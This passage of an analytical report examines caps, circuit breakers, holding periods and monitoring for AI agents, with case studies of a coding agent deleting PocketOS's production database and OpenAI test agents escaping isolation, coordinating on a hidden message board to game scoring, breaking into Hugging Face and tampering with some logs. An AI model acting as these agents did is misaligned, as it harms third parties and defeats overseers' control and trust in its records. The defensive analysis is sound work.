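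Slow misuse stays within the limit and never causes a refusal. A false supplier that collects €1,600 a day stays under the purchasing company's daily cap and receives €48,000 in 30 days. Total budgets have the same weakness if they are renewed automatically. A monthly budget of $500 limits the loss to $500 only if somebody checks the spending before renewing it. Otherwise, the budget works as a monthly rate cap, and the loss can reach $6,000 in a year.

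The most basic requirement is that the agent cannot change the cap. An instruction in the agent's prompt to spend no more than $500 does not enforce that limit, because the model may misread it, stop following it in a long session or receive a later message that contradicts it. A limit in a configuration file is little better if the agent can edit the file. In the Nimda experiments, the worm ran inside a simulated Windows computer and the throttle ran in the Linux system underneath, where Nimda could not reach it. On an ordinary machine, a worm with full control might be able to switch the throttle off.

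Even a cap enforced outside the agent depends on software that can fail. If the counter becomes unavailable, the gateway has to refuse all requests or let them all through until someone repairs the counter. Refusing all requests preserves the cap's guarantee but interrupts every honest agent.

### One call that deleted a database

Caps on the number of actions offer no protection if a single permitted action can do most of the damage. In late April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent ran in the programming tool Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, said the deletion took one call and nine seconds, according to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*.

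Crane reports that the agent was working on a routine task when it found a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It used an access token from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and Crane said he had not known that it could also delete data.

Railway has confirmed the main facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for the company, Abdelwahab explains that the token gave access to the customer's entire account. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the older interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Crane believed the backups were gone too, but according to Abdelwahab they only appeared to be unavailable, and Railway kept further copies elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that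 deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway restored the data, apparently in full.

Detection was fast in this case. Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the deletion was already complete, and more than 30 hours after it Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

A rate cap or a call budget would not have prevented the deletion either, since even a limit of one call a day would have allowed it. The formula v × (b + rt) gives a small number only if v is small, and here v was the value of the whole database. The agent's standing instructions prohibited destructive commands that nobody had asked for, but nothing outside the model enforced that rule.

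Narrower permissions could have prevented the loss. Railway also offers tokens that work only within one workspace, one project or one environment, such as a test copy of the software. Abdelwahab concedes that it wasn't obvious which token to choose when creating one, and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required. However, these three kinds of token restrict where an agent can act, but not what it can do there. A project token would still have allowed the deletion if it covered the live database. The provider has to restrict tokens by type of action to guarantee that one for managing domains can do nothing else.

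Another reported deletion shows that the right cap depends on how much damage a single action can do. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wiped out a developer's files at that speed, or about 466 files a second. If it deleted them one at a time, a limit of one deletion per second would have allowed only about a hundred deletions in that time. If it deleted a whole folder with a single command, the command would have counted as one deletion and the limit would not have saved any of the files.

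After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour undo period to deletions made through the interface that the agent had used. Railway's announcement, *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), gives the incident as the reason. In the formula, the change lowers v but not the number of calls, because an owner who notices a deletion within two days now has an interruption instead of losing the database. The undo period would not help if an agent used a similar token to send the data to a stranger.

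## Circuit breakers, holding periods and approvals

Like several other measures, Railway's 48-hour undo period falls between an alert and a cap. It can reverse a deletion, but only if the owner notices in time. A circuit breaker automatically halts or slows a system when a monitored quantity crosses a threshold. A holding period delays an action's effect so someone can still cancel it. Blocking checks and human approvals can stop an action before it happens. All of these can stop harm, but most work only if a person or a program detects the problem in time.

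### From measurement to restart

A circuit breaker measures some quantity, trips when that quantity crosses a threshold, halts the activity and eventually allows a restart.

Circuit breakers measure something related to the number of compromised agents, such as traffic, because a company that could identify those agents would isolate them directly. Suppose 1,000 agents normally send 10 messages a minute each, for a total of 10,000, and a compromised agent sends 60. Each compromised agent then adds 50 messages a minute, so a breaker set at 11,000 trips when 20 agents are compromised. It also trips if honest traffic rises by 10% on a busy morning. If each compromised agent sent only five extra messages a minute, the breaker would not trip until 200 were compromised.

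The halt takes effect some time after the crossing. Suppose the message counts are 40 seconds old when the breaker reads them, and the halt needs another 20 seconds to reach every agent. A cascade with a doubling time of 30 seconds doubles twice in that minute:

20 × 2^(60/30) = 80.

About 50 agents are already compromised when the breaker trips, and 80 when the halt takes effect. In general, if a breaker is set to trip at n compromised agents and the total lag is T, then n × 2^(T/d) agents are compromised when the halt takes effect. The overshoot is this number minus n. The table shows the number compromised at the halt for a breaker set to trip at 20, provided there are enough agents to compromise.

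| Lag (T) | Doubling time of 30 seconds | Doubling time of 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 25 | 20 |
| 60 seconds | 80 | 23 |
| 5 minutes | 20,480 | 40 |

For the fast cascade to end with 20 compromised agents after a 60-second lag, the breaker would have to trip at 5. Five compromised agents raise traffic by 2.5%, and a rise that size probably happens on many ordinary days. Even a breaker that tripped at the first compromised agent would leave four. Shortening the lag is the better remedy, because cutting it to 30 seconds reduces the final number from 80 to 40 without adding false halts.

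Restarting needs as much care as halting. Software circuit breakers, which cut off failing services, usually restart them in stages. After a set time, the breaker lets a few requests through. If they succeed, it resumes normal service, and otherwise it blocks everything again. This test works poorly for compromised agents, because a payment to a false supplier succeeds like any other. If one compromised agent survives the halt and the number of compromised agents still doubles every 30 seconds, it will reach 20 again in a little over two minutes.

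### Tiered breakers in a market of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose circuit breakers for a market in which large numbers of agents trade tasks and services. They are concerned that a group of agents might develop abilities that none of them has alone. The breakers are one part of a layered design.

Their breakers respond in tiers. The mildest response raises the cost of transactions or limits the request rate for particular fast-moving agents or parts of the market. The most severe pauses all non-essential activity. A halt automatically sends the anomaly for analysis, and full operation resumes only after the analysis classifies the anomaly and, if necessary, the operators contain it.

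Every trigger on their list needs monitoring, but some demand much more of the monitor than others.

| Trigger | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|
| A rapid rise in transactions between agents | A counter and a normal rate for comparison |
| One group of agents taking an unusual share of resources | A record of use, and knowledge of which agents belong together |
| Agents creating new tools unusually fast | A record of all tools, and a way to tell new ones from variants |
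| Volatility and other signs of risk to the whole system | A choice of indicators, and enough history to show what is normal |

The transaction counter comes closest to a cap, since it doesn't depend on whether a transaction is honest. Unlike a cap, it leaves agents unrestricted until the count rises. Agents that hide their common ownership could escape the resource trigger altogether. Tomašev and colleagues give no numerical thresholds for the breakers, so readers can't calculate the overshoot from the proposal.

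Reid and colleagues use the term "circuit breaker" more broadly, to include hard limits on an agent's rate of actions and total resource use, which are caps if they always apply. They add that choosing the thresholds is difficult.

### How long to hold an action

A holding period puts a compulsory wait of length H between a decision and its effect. It prevents the loss only if the time L from the decision to finding and cancelling the harmful action is shorter than H. Otherwise, the action goes ahead as if there had been no wait. H serves as the protection time P in Schwartau's condition, with the advantage that anyone can measure it with a clock.

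Suppose the purchasing company's gateway held every payment to a new supplier for an hour. The first false payment, ordered at 9:00, would be due to leave at 10:00, a minute after the company stopped the agents, so the company would lose nothing. With a 30-minute hold, the 15 payments ordered up to 9:28 would have left by then, costing €6,000. With no hold, the first department's 30 payments and the second department's 15 cost €18,000.

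Both results assume that the colleague who revokes the agents' access also cancels the queued payments, and that the monitor counts payments when the agents order them. If it counted only completed payments, the one-hour wait would also delay the alert by an hour. The tenth payment would leave at 10:18 and the halt would come at 10:59. By then 45 payments would have left, 30 from the first department and 15 from the second, so the company would still lose €18,000.

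A holding period is particularly useful for single irreversible acts, such as e-mailing a customer list to a stranger. If the mail server holds attachments to unfamiliar addresses for 20 minutes and the company can respond within 15, it can stop the e-mail before the list is sent.

Reid and colleagues recommend two waits of this kind. They classify mandatory delays between an agent's decision and its action in a market as prevention, because the delays slow feedback between agents, and clearance periods, during which the people responsible can stop a transaction before it becomes final, as recovery. In their example of a market that needs delays, one insurer or energy company cuts its price slightly and a large population of shopping agents switches to it at once. If all the agents waited exactly an hour, however, they would all switch an hour later. The delay makes the rush smaller only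 if the seller, a regulator or the agents themselves do something useful in the meantime.

Holding messages between agents slows a cascade even if nobody responds to it, because the delay lengthens the generation time g and with it the doubling time. The earlier cascade, with an R of 2 and replies every 30 seconds, passed 1,000 agents in about five minutes. If the system holds each message for five minutes, g rises to five and a half minutes and the cascade reaches only about two agents in the same time. But a legitimate task with ten handovers then takes 55 minutes instead of five, which few companies would accept for all their messages.

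### Waiting before installing new software

The best evidence on holding periods comes from software packages, the components that programmers take from public registries. Tools such as GitHub's Dependabot propose new versions automatically, and some projects install them without human review. An attacker who takes over a popular package can therefore reach thousands of projects with one release. A holding period, often called a cooldown, stops a project from installing a new version for the first few days after its release. This protects the project if someone discovers the malicious version and the registry withdraws it before the period ends.

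Malicious package versions are often discovered quickly. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), William Woodruff examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight had a window of opportunity of less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have blocked them. In the attack on Axios, a JavaScript package with more than 100 million downloads a week, someone flagged the malicious version after about three hours, according to the security company ReversingLabs. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* also reports that discovery usually takes hours.

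GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (July 2026) announced that Dependabot would by default wait at least three days before proposing a new package version. That is 24 times the three hours it took to discover the Axios release. Security updates are exempt because a delay would leave known vulnerabilities unpatched.

Ten attacks are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, and the sample can't include attacks that nobody has discovered. Some malicious releases also go undetected for longer than any convenient waiting period. The backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many Linux systems, went unnoticed for about five weeks in 2024. Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* adds that automatic scanners find a malicious package only if they have rules for the signs the attacker leaves. Ordinary programming mistakes can also remain undiscovered long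 after the waiting period ends.

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* raises the more basic objection that cautious users rely on less cautious ones to install the new version first and get hacked. If attacks are discovered only through their victims, a wait that everybody adopts just postpones the discovery, as the one-hour hold did when the monitor counted only completed payments. The objection is weaker where scanners and researchers examine new releases without installing them in working systems. It therefore matters how many discoveries depend on victims, which the speed of discovery alone doesn't show.

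Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* that nobody yet knows how much early adopters of the Dependabot cooldown have gained. They examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, up to the end of April 2026, and found that 135 had adopted this optional wait. Among the settings with a general delay, 64.3% used seven days. One further project appeared to have a waiting period but had misspelled the name of the setting, so Dependabot treated the missing value as zero and didn't delay any updates.

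Coding agents make it more important that a holding period cover every project, because they can update packages on their own initiative. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes an agent that updated an experimental project and pulled in a compromised release of LiteLLM, a package for working with language models. The security team didn't monitor that part of the company, and an unusual load on the system revealed the infection. If each project sets its own holding period, an experiment like this can easily go without one. A company can cover such projects by enforcing the holding period on a package server that all its machines have to use.

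### Classifiers and human approval

A blocking classifier is a program, often another language model, that scores each message or action and blocks those that look too dangerous. It can stop a cascade without catching every hostile message, as long as it brings R below 1. Blocking a share c of hostile messages reduces R to R × (1 − c), so if R is 3, the classifier has to block just over two thirds of them. The most compliant model in the *AgentWorm* study would compromise about 84 others over its lifetime in a large population, so a classifier would have to block almost 99% of hostile messages.

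This calculation assumes the classifier's misses are independent. If the classifier misses one wording and the agents copy that wording exactly, it will miss every copy, and R will not change.

The chance of a false block grows with the number of actions in a task. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of honest actions, a task with 50 actions has a 4.9% chance of at least one false block. At 1%, the chance is 39%. A false alert takes a reviewer a few minutes, whereas a false block may interrupt the whole task. At half a second each, the checks also add 100 seconds to a task with 200 actions.

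Human approval is slower still, so it suits a small number of important decisions. Reid and colleagues recommend it for irreversible or high-value transactions and would leave low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules. If 100 agents each request three approvals an hour and each request takes two minutes to review, the work requires ten people. If only one request in 20 needs a person, a single reviewer can handle each hour's requests in 30 minutes.

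Approval requests can overload reviewers, as alerts can. Harm continues while alerts wait for review, but a backlog of approval requests delays honest work and puts reviewers under pressure to approve faster. Reid and colleagues warn that repeated requests can make approval a reflex. They suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing or pausing low-priority agents above that limit. They also suggest adding known bad requests to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. Tomašev and colleagues add that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people who check it.

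An attentive reviewer can also approve a harmful action if the request looks normal. A €400 payment to a supplier in the company's supplier file gives no cause for suspicion. The reviewer would need evidence from outside the file, such as a call to the supplier on an independently verified number.

The operator also has to decide what happens when a check returns no result, for instance because the classifier has crashed or the reviewer is asleep.

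| Measure | If it fails to recognise the harm | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | The agents continue | The agents continue, unless missing data also trigger a halt |
| Holding period | The action takes effect after the wait | The action takes effect after the wait |
| Blocking classifier | The action goes ahead | Depends on what the operator chose in advance |
| Human approval | The action goes ahead | The action waits |

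An action under a holding period goes ahead unless someone objects, while an action that needs approval stays blocked until someone approves it. The approval requirement therefore blocks the action overnight even if nobody knows that anything is wrong, and it is the only control in the table that works like a cap. This is a good reason to require approval for the few actions that could cause losses a company could not absorb, and to use a holding period for the rest.

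### What a halt has to reach

Stopping one agent may leave most of the system running. In the earlier example, three levels of sub-agents brought the total to 156 agents. If an operator terminates only the top agent, the other 155 keep running, possibly unsupervised. Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which an agent that is shutting down signals its sub-agents to do the same. They also recommend a maximum lifetime for each agent, so that agents that miss the signal eventually stop.

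Recursive shutdown relies on each agent to pass the signal on, and an agent that has crashed or is under hostile control may not do so. It is safer for the platform that runs the agents to keep its own list of them and stop each one directly. Tomašev and colleagues likewise want a reliable record of every process that an agent has started or delegated elsewhere in the market. The platform should also block the creation of new agents before it stops the existing ones, or new sub-agents may appear during the shutdown.

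Revoking an agent's access tokens may not stop it immediately, because some services check only whether a token is genuine and unexpired. If tokens last 15 minutes, the circuit breaker may take 15 minutes to work, long enough for a cascade that doubles every 30 seconds to double 30 times. Services can avoid this by checking each request against a current list of revoked tokens, though this adds some delay to each request.

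A change in authority also has to reach agents that are in the middle of a task. Reid and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent with permission to spend $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, its owner notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. But the agent checked its authority only at the beginning, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Because another company is now party to the deal, the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. The agent could have prevented this by checking its authority again just before it committed.

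When a cascade crosses from one company's platform to another's, no single operator can halt it. Reid and colleagues note that nobody has brought the operators together to arrange a joint halt. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted other companies' business.

### When the halt itself does harm

A halt stops legitimate work along with harmful work, and it can leave a task half finished, such as when a customer has been charged for an order that no agent has placed. More seriously, a circuit breaker can encourage the behaviour it is meant to stop.

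China's stock market is the standard example. From January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day under the new rule, and again on 7 January, when it closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

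Critics blamed a magnet effect. As the market's fall approached 5%, investors had a reason to sell before trading paused. After the pause, they had a reason to sell quickly, because a further fall of two percentage points would close the market. Chinese shares had other reasons to fall that week, but the narrow gap between the thresholds made a rush to sell more likely.

The comparison with agents holds only partly. An approaching halt doesn't make a self-copying message spread faster, but it might make honest agents act faster if they can see the count rising and have deadlines to meet. An attacker who knows the threshold could also stay just below it, or deliberately trigger a halt to shut down a competitor's business.

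Better-designed halts can reduce these problems. Reid and colleagues want to hide the trigger conditions from participants in a shared system so that agents can't exploit them. Tomašev and colleagues describe a tiered design that can start by slowing particular agents, which leaves less reason to rush than a sudden stop for everyone. They also call for procedures to resume work safely if an interruption proves unnecessary.

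US stock markets space their thresholds more widely, pausing for 15 minutes after falls of 7% and 13% and closing for the day at 20%. In March 2020, the market hit the 7% threshold on four days but never reached 13%. The pauses did not set off the immediate second halt seen in China, though this doesn't prove that they calmed investors.

A halt can also be very short. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 temporarily wiped about $1 trillion off US shares, according to Reid and colleagues. During the crash, an automatic rule in Chicago paused trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds. The future's price stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to recover. Many individual shares, which the pause did not cover, kept falling for several more minutes.

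## Two incidents in detail: Knight Capital in 2012 and OpenAI's agents in 2026

The five-second pause in Chicago was automatic, but at the US stockbroker Knight Capital in 2012 and at OpenAI in 2026, people had to decide whether to stop software that was doing harm. Both companies had warnings before the worst of the harm but did not prevent it.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight's failure involved conventional trading software, not language-model agents, and there was no attacker. The case is relevant because the software took millions of actions while people were still working out what was wrong. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the events in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

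Knight handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. Its order router split customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers over several days, but a technician missed one server. That server still had a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter it relied on without retesting the function. The new code reused the setting that had once switched this function on. When customer orders arrived with that setting, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran the old function and kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled.

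| Stage | New York time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| First fault | From 27 July | A technician fails to copy the new code to one of eight servers |
| First signal | 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system starts sending e-mails that name the old function, 97 of them before the market opens |
| First loss | 9:30 a.m. | The market opens and the eighth server starts trading |
| Recognition | Around 9:30 a.m. | Senior staff see a large volume of positions building up in one account |
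| Failed repair | Before the halt | Staff remove the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly |
| Halt | About 10:15 a.m. | Knight stops sending the orders |

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, which pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Other investors also got better or worse prices than they would have without Knight's trades. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

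Measured from the first bad trade, the detection delay was close to zero, because senior staff saw the positions as the market opened. Nearly all of the time it took to stop the trading was response delay. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight's main monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits that applied, and fell behind when trading was heavy, as it was that morning. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading.

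The fault had not spread between servers until their attempted repair spread it to the seven healthy ones. Those servers also still contained the old function, and removing the new code allowed incoming orders to activate it.

### What would have stopped the losses at Knight

The 97 e-mails are the best argument for detection in this case, because they began 89 minutes before the market opened, when Knight had not yet lost any money. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the events if it had monitored these messages. But Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The SEC also wrote that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server.

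Once trading had started, a faster response would have reduced the loss but not prevented it. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes. At that rate, Knight would still have lost about $51 million if its team had disconnected the router after five minutes. The loss would probably have been smaller, because the failed repair that increased the number of faulty orders came later.

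A cap would have limited the loss much more. Knight had assigned the account a limit of $2 million, counting purchases and sales together, but no software enforced it. The unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, an enforced limit would have stopped the trading in about a second. If Knight had lost the same 7% on the smaller position, it would have lost about $140,000.

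These estimates are rough, because some orders would already have been on their way to the exchanges and a strict limit might have blocked legitimate trades in the same account. But the limit did not have to be strict. Knight would have reached a limit of $200 million, a hundred times higher, after about 80 seconds, having lost roughly $14 million.

Knight limited each order's price to within 9.5% of the best price in the market. The limit did not apply to these 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened. It would probably have made little difference anyway, because an order at a normal price passes such a check however many times the router repeats it. Comparing the number of orders leaving the router with the number entering it would have worked better, and would not have required anyone to understand the fault. The SEC criticised Knight for lacking such a control.

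### Rule 15c3-5 and why it requires checks in advance

US law already required Knight to have limits of this kind. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It covers brokers with direct access to exchanges and requires controls that prevent

- orders that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital threshold, for each customer and for the broker as a whole, and
- erroneous orders, meaning those with an abnormal price or size and those that appear to be duplicates.

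The threshold for the whole broker works like the shared budgets described earlier. Both controls have to act before an order reaches the market. Knight's monitoring tool recorded positions only after the trades, so it could not meet this requirement however closely someone watched it.

The SEC gave two main reasons for the rule. It treated brokers as gatekeepers, because one broker's error can endanger other investors and the stability of the financial system as well as the broker itself. It also argued that automated trading is so fast that a manageable error can become an extreme event without suitable controls. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* quotes Andrew Ceresney, then co-director of enforcement, making a similar argument about the pace of trading. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the first enforcement action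 under the rule.

The rule had applied for more than a year before the incident, but it did not protect Knight. The company's compliance department had reviewed its controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or that the monitoring tool could not block an order. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate quotes. The company fixed that system without checking whether others could also send erroneous orders. A company should test its cap by trying to exceed it, which Knight's reviewers apparently never did.

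A cap is also easy to enforce on a conventional router because, unlike the agents in OpenAI's tests, the router does not look for a way around the limit.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents in isolated environments that were supposed to have no open internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Agents escaped these environments and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

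Most of the timeline comes from the technical report that OpenAI published in August. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research carried out a separate investigation of the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices, for which they took no payment. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. Their remit did not include the quality of OpenAI's monitoring and response, so OpenAI is the only source for the dates of the internal alerts.

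| Date (UTC) | Event | Days from the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for others on an internal server that supplies software packages | 60 before |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and around this time an OpenAI team notices both the messages and the forbidden access | 46 before |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that stopping the test is not required | 14 before |
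| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of the server, shut it down and revoke the agents' credentials | 6 before |
| 7 July | Tests resume with a rebuilt server | 4 before |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | 3 before |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access | 2 after |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests | 8 after |
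| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in | 9 after |

The first signal, on 26 May, came from people who happened to see what the agents were doing. On 27 June, the responders who investigated the alert identified the message board but did not stop the test. OpenAI acted on 5 July, but only after heavy use by the agents had made the server unavailable. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate how significant the communication between agents was.

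### How 700 agents joined the attack

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the new round of tests. They were supposed to work in isolation, but some found the new message board. Wijk and colleagues report that over 50 agents had joined within a few hours of the first message. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had found the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they worked together on other ways to get a passing score. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

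Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose internal data. Another agent repeated the attack and posted the result on the board, and hundreds of others stopped their own work to join in. By afternoon, about 700 agents were taking part. Of the 533 active on the board at the time, more than 90% joined quickly. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but expected it to help the group.

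These figures give a crude estimate of how fast the behaviour spread. Growth from one agent to 700 takes about 9.5 doublings. OpenAI dates the first disclosure of data to 4:38 a.m., so if 700 agents were involved by 4 p.m., the number doubled every 72 minutes on average. Growth was probably less regular than this, because a message on a shared board can reach every reader at once and because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. Many agents also found the board on their own and were already looking for ways to cheat, so one agent did not compromise the next in the usual sense.

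Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July, according to its technical timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That is about five a minute, far below Knight's 1,500 trades a second. But the agents kept going day and night, and in under 13 hours they went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to controlling parts of several server clusters.

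The agents ran code on 41 production workers, the processes that handle datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or data.

### A weekend at Hugging Face

The break-in began on a Saturday. Several of Hugging Face's security systems recorded unusual activity, and a language model that sorts such signals connected them correctly. But Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* reports that the company did not rate the finding critical enough to wake its response team in time. Recorded Future uses the case to promote its security services, but Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* also reports that the system failed to alert the on-call team.

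Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on Monday, 13 July, and the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined support that date. Tech Trenches gives 16 July, the day Hugging Face announced the incident. The last action Hugging Face recovered came about 58 hours after the first disclosure of data. The agents got from one worker to several clusters in less than a quarter of that time, so a halt on Saturday evening could have prevented much of the damage.

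Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. When it investigated the attack, the safeguards in commercial AI models blocked analysis of the attack data because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used an open model on its own machines instead and finished in hours work that would usually take days.

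OpenAI did not know at this stage that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was affected. Three days later, it contacted Hugging Face again about credentials it had found during its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI discovered its role when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked those credentials.

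### A failure of prevention or of response

One reading is that prevention failed, because isolation is a preventive control and the agents got past it. They reached the internet in May, and again less than two days after OpenAI had rebuilt the server and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. Anyone who argues for caps on the assumption that agents cannot bypass them has to account for this. OpenAI concludes that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust.

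The other reading is that the response failed. OpenAI received an alert two weeks before the break-in, which is far longer than anyone needs to stop a test, and shut down the server six days before the break-in. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. An opinion piece in CyberScoop argues that detection worked but came too late, and that OpenAI noticed only after its models had reached another company's database. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but not of the earlier one.

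The two readings are compatible, but the second explains more of the timeline. The isolation failed first, which made a response necessary, and OpenAI then had several chances to respond before the agents reached Hugging Face. The case is therefore weak evidence that cascades are too fast for people to respond to, and much stronger evidence that an alert has no effect if the people who receive it decide to let the agents continue.

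On 19 July, the monitoring tool raised the alarm at 12:03, but responders didn't begin to stop the tests until 17:37, five and a half hours later. At 14:43, agents were reading 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own cloud systems. Stopping the tests within two and a half hours of the alarm would have prevented this.

The case may not be typical of agents in ordinary use. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards it uses in its products, mostly on a research model it had trained to be especially persistent. In a test OpenAI designed after the incident, the standard ChatGPT setup could reduce the tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

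### Would monitoring the agents' reasoning have been enough?

OpenAI has since expanded its chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works. According to OpenAI's report, the system it now uses, which it deployed after the incident, would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems".

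The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about the message board and their plans, and Wijk and colleagues found little sign that they tried to disguise their reasoning. The new message board started at 16:01 on 8 July, so the monitor could have taken about 36 hours to raise an alert and still been a day early.

Records of the agents' actions may be less reliable. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they received from OpenAI. The entries they found were small, obvious tests.

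Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have tested the claim, and OpenAI gives no false-positive rate for the monitor. OpenAI also already knew what to look for when it made the assessment. If a monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of 30,000 agents, staff would receive 30 false alerts from a single round of tests.

Paging staff a day early would have helped only if they had then stopped the test. On 27 June, staff received an alert 14 days early and let the test continue. OpenAI has therefore also changed how staff are expected to respond. It aims to notify them within 30 minutes of a monitor finding concerning activity. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page.

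If both targets had applied on 19 July and staff had met them, the tests would have stopped by about 13:03, well before the agents read the 956 secrets. With a doubling time of 72 minutes, an hour is also short enough to stop an attack like the one on 11 July while few agents are involved. However, OpenAI has not yet shown how often it meets these targets.

### Which caps might have limited the harm

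Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues tested other limits, so it is a matter of inference which of them would have worked.

The most promising measure is a limit on communication. These agents had no legitimate reason to contact one another, so OpenAI could have blocked all communication between them without obstructing the tests. Removing the shared credential on 5 and 6 July was not enough, and agents started a new board two days later. Wijk and colleagues explain that the permissions needed to install packages also let agents leave messages. OpenAI would probably have had to give each agent a separate copy of the package server, so that they had no common place to write.

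That would have made it much harder for 700 agents to join the attack, but it might not have prevented the break-in. The agent that found the way into Hugging Face on 11 July had also found usable credentials the day before, so it might have done both alone. Agents also exchanged a small share of their messages through other services. A rate cap on messages would have achieved less, because an agent can post a stolen credential in one message, and the 1,200 agents sent an average of about 58 messages and files each.

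Limits on credentials would have had to come mostly from Hugging Face. The agents started with 14 credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed in public, and OpenAI could not restrict those credentials. Inside Hugging Face, one credential let an agent list about 54 connected destinations. If each credential had worked for only one cluster, the agents would have needed a new one for every step. Recorded Future reports that Hugging Face has since narrowed the scope of its credentials. Narrower credentials would limit how far an attack can spread from one compromised machine, but they would not protect the data on that machine.

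Limits on network access are harder to assess, because the isolation that failed was already one of them. A data budget might have stopped the largest transfer, a private file of 731 megabytes, but it would not have stopped the theft of passwords and keys, which take up very little space. Hugging Face exists to distribute large files, so a tight data budget there would also affect ordinary users.

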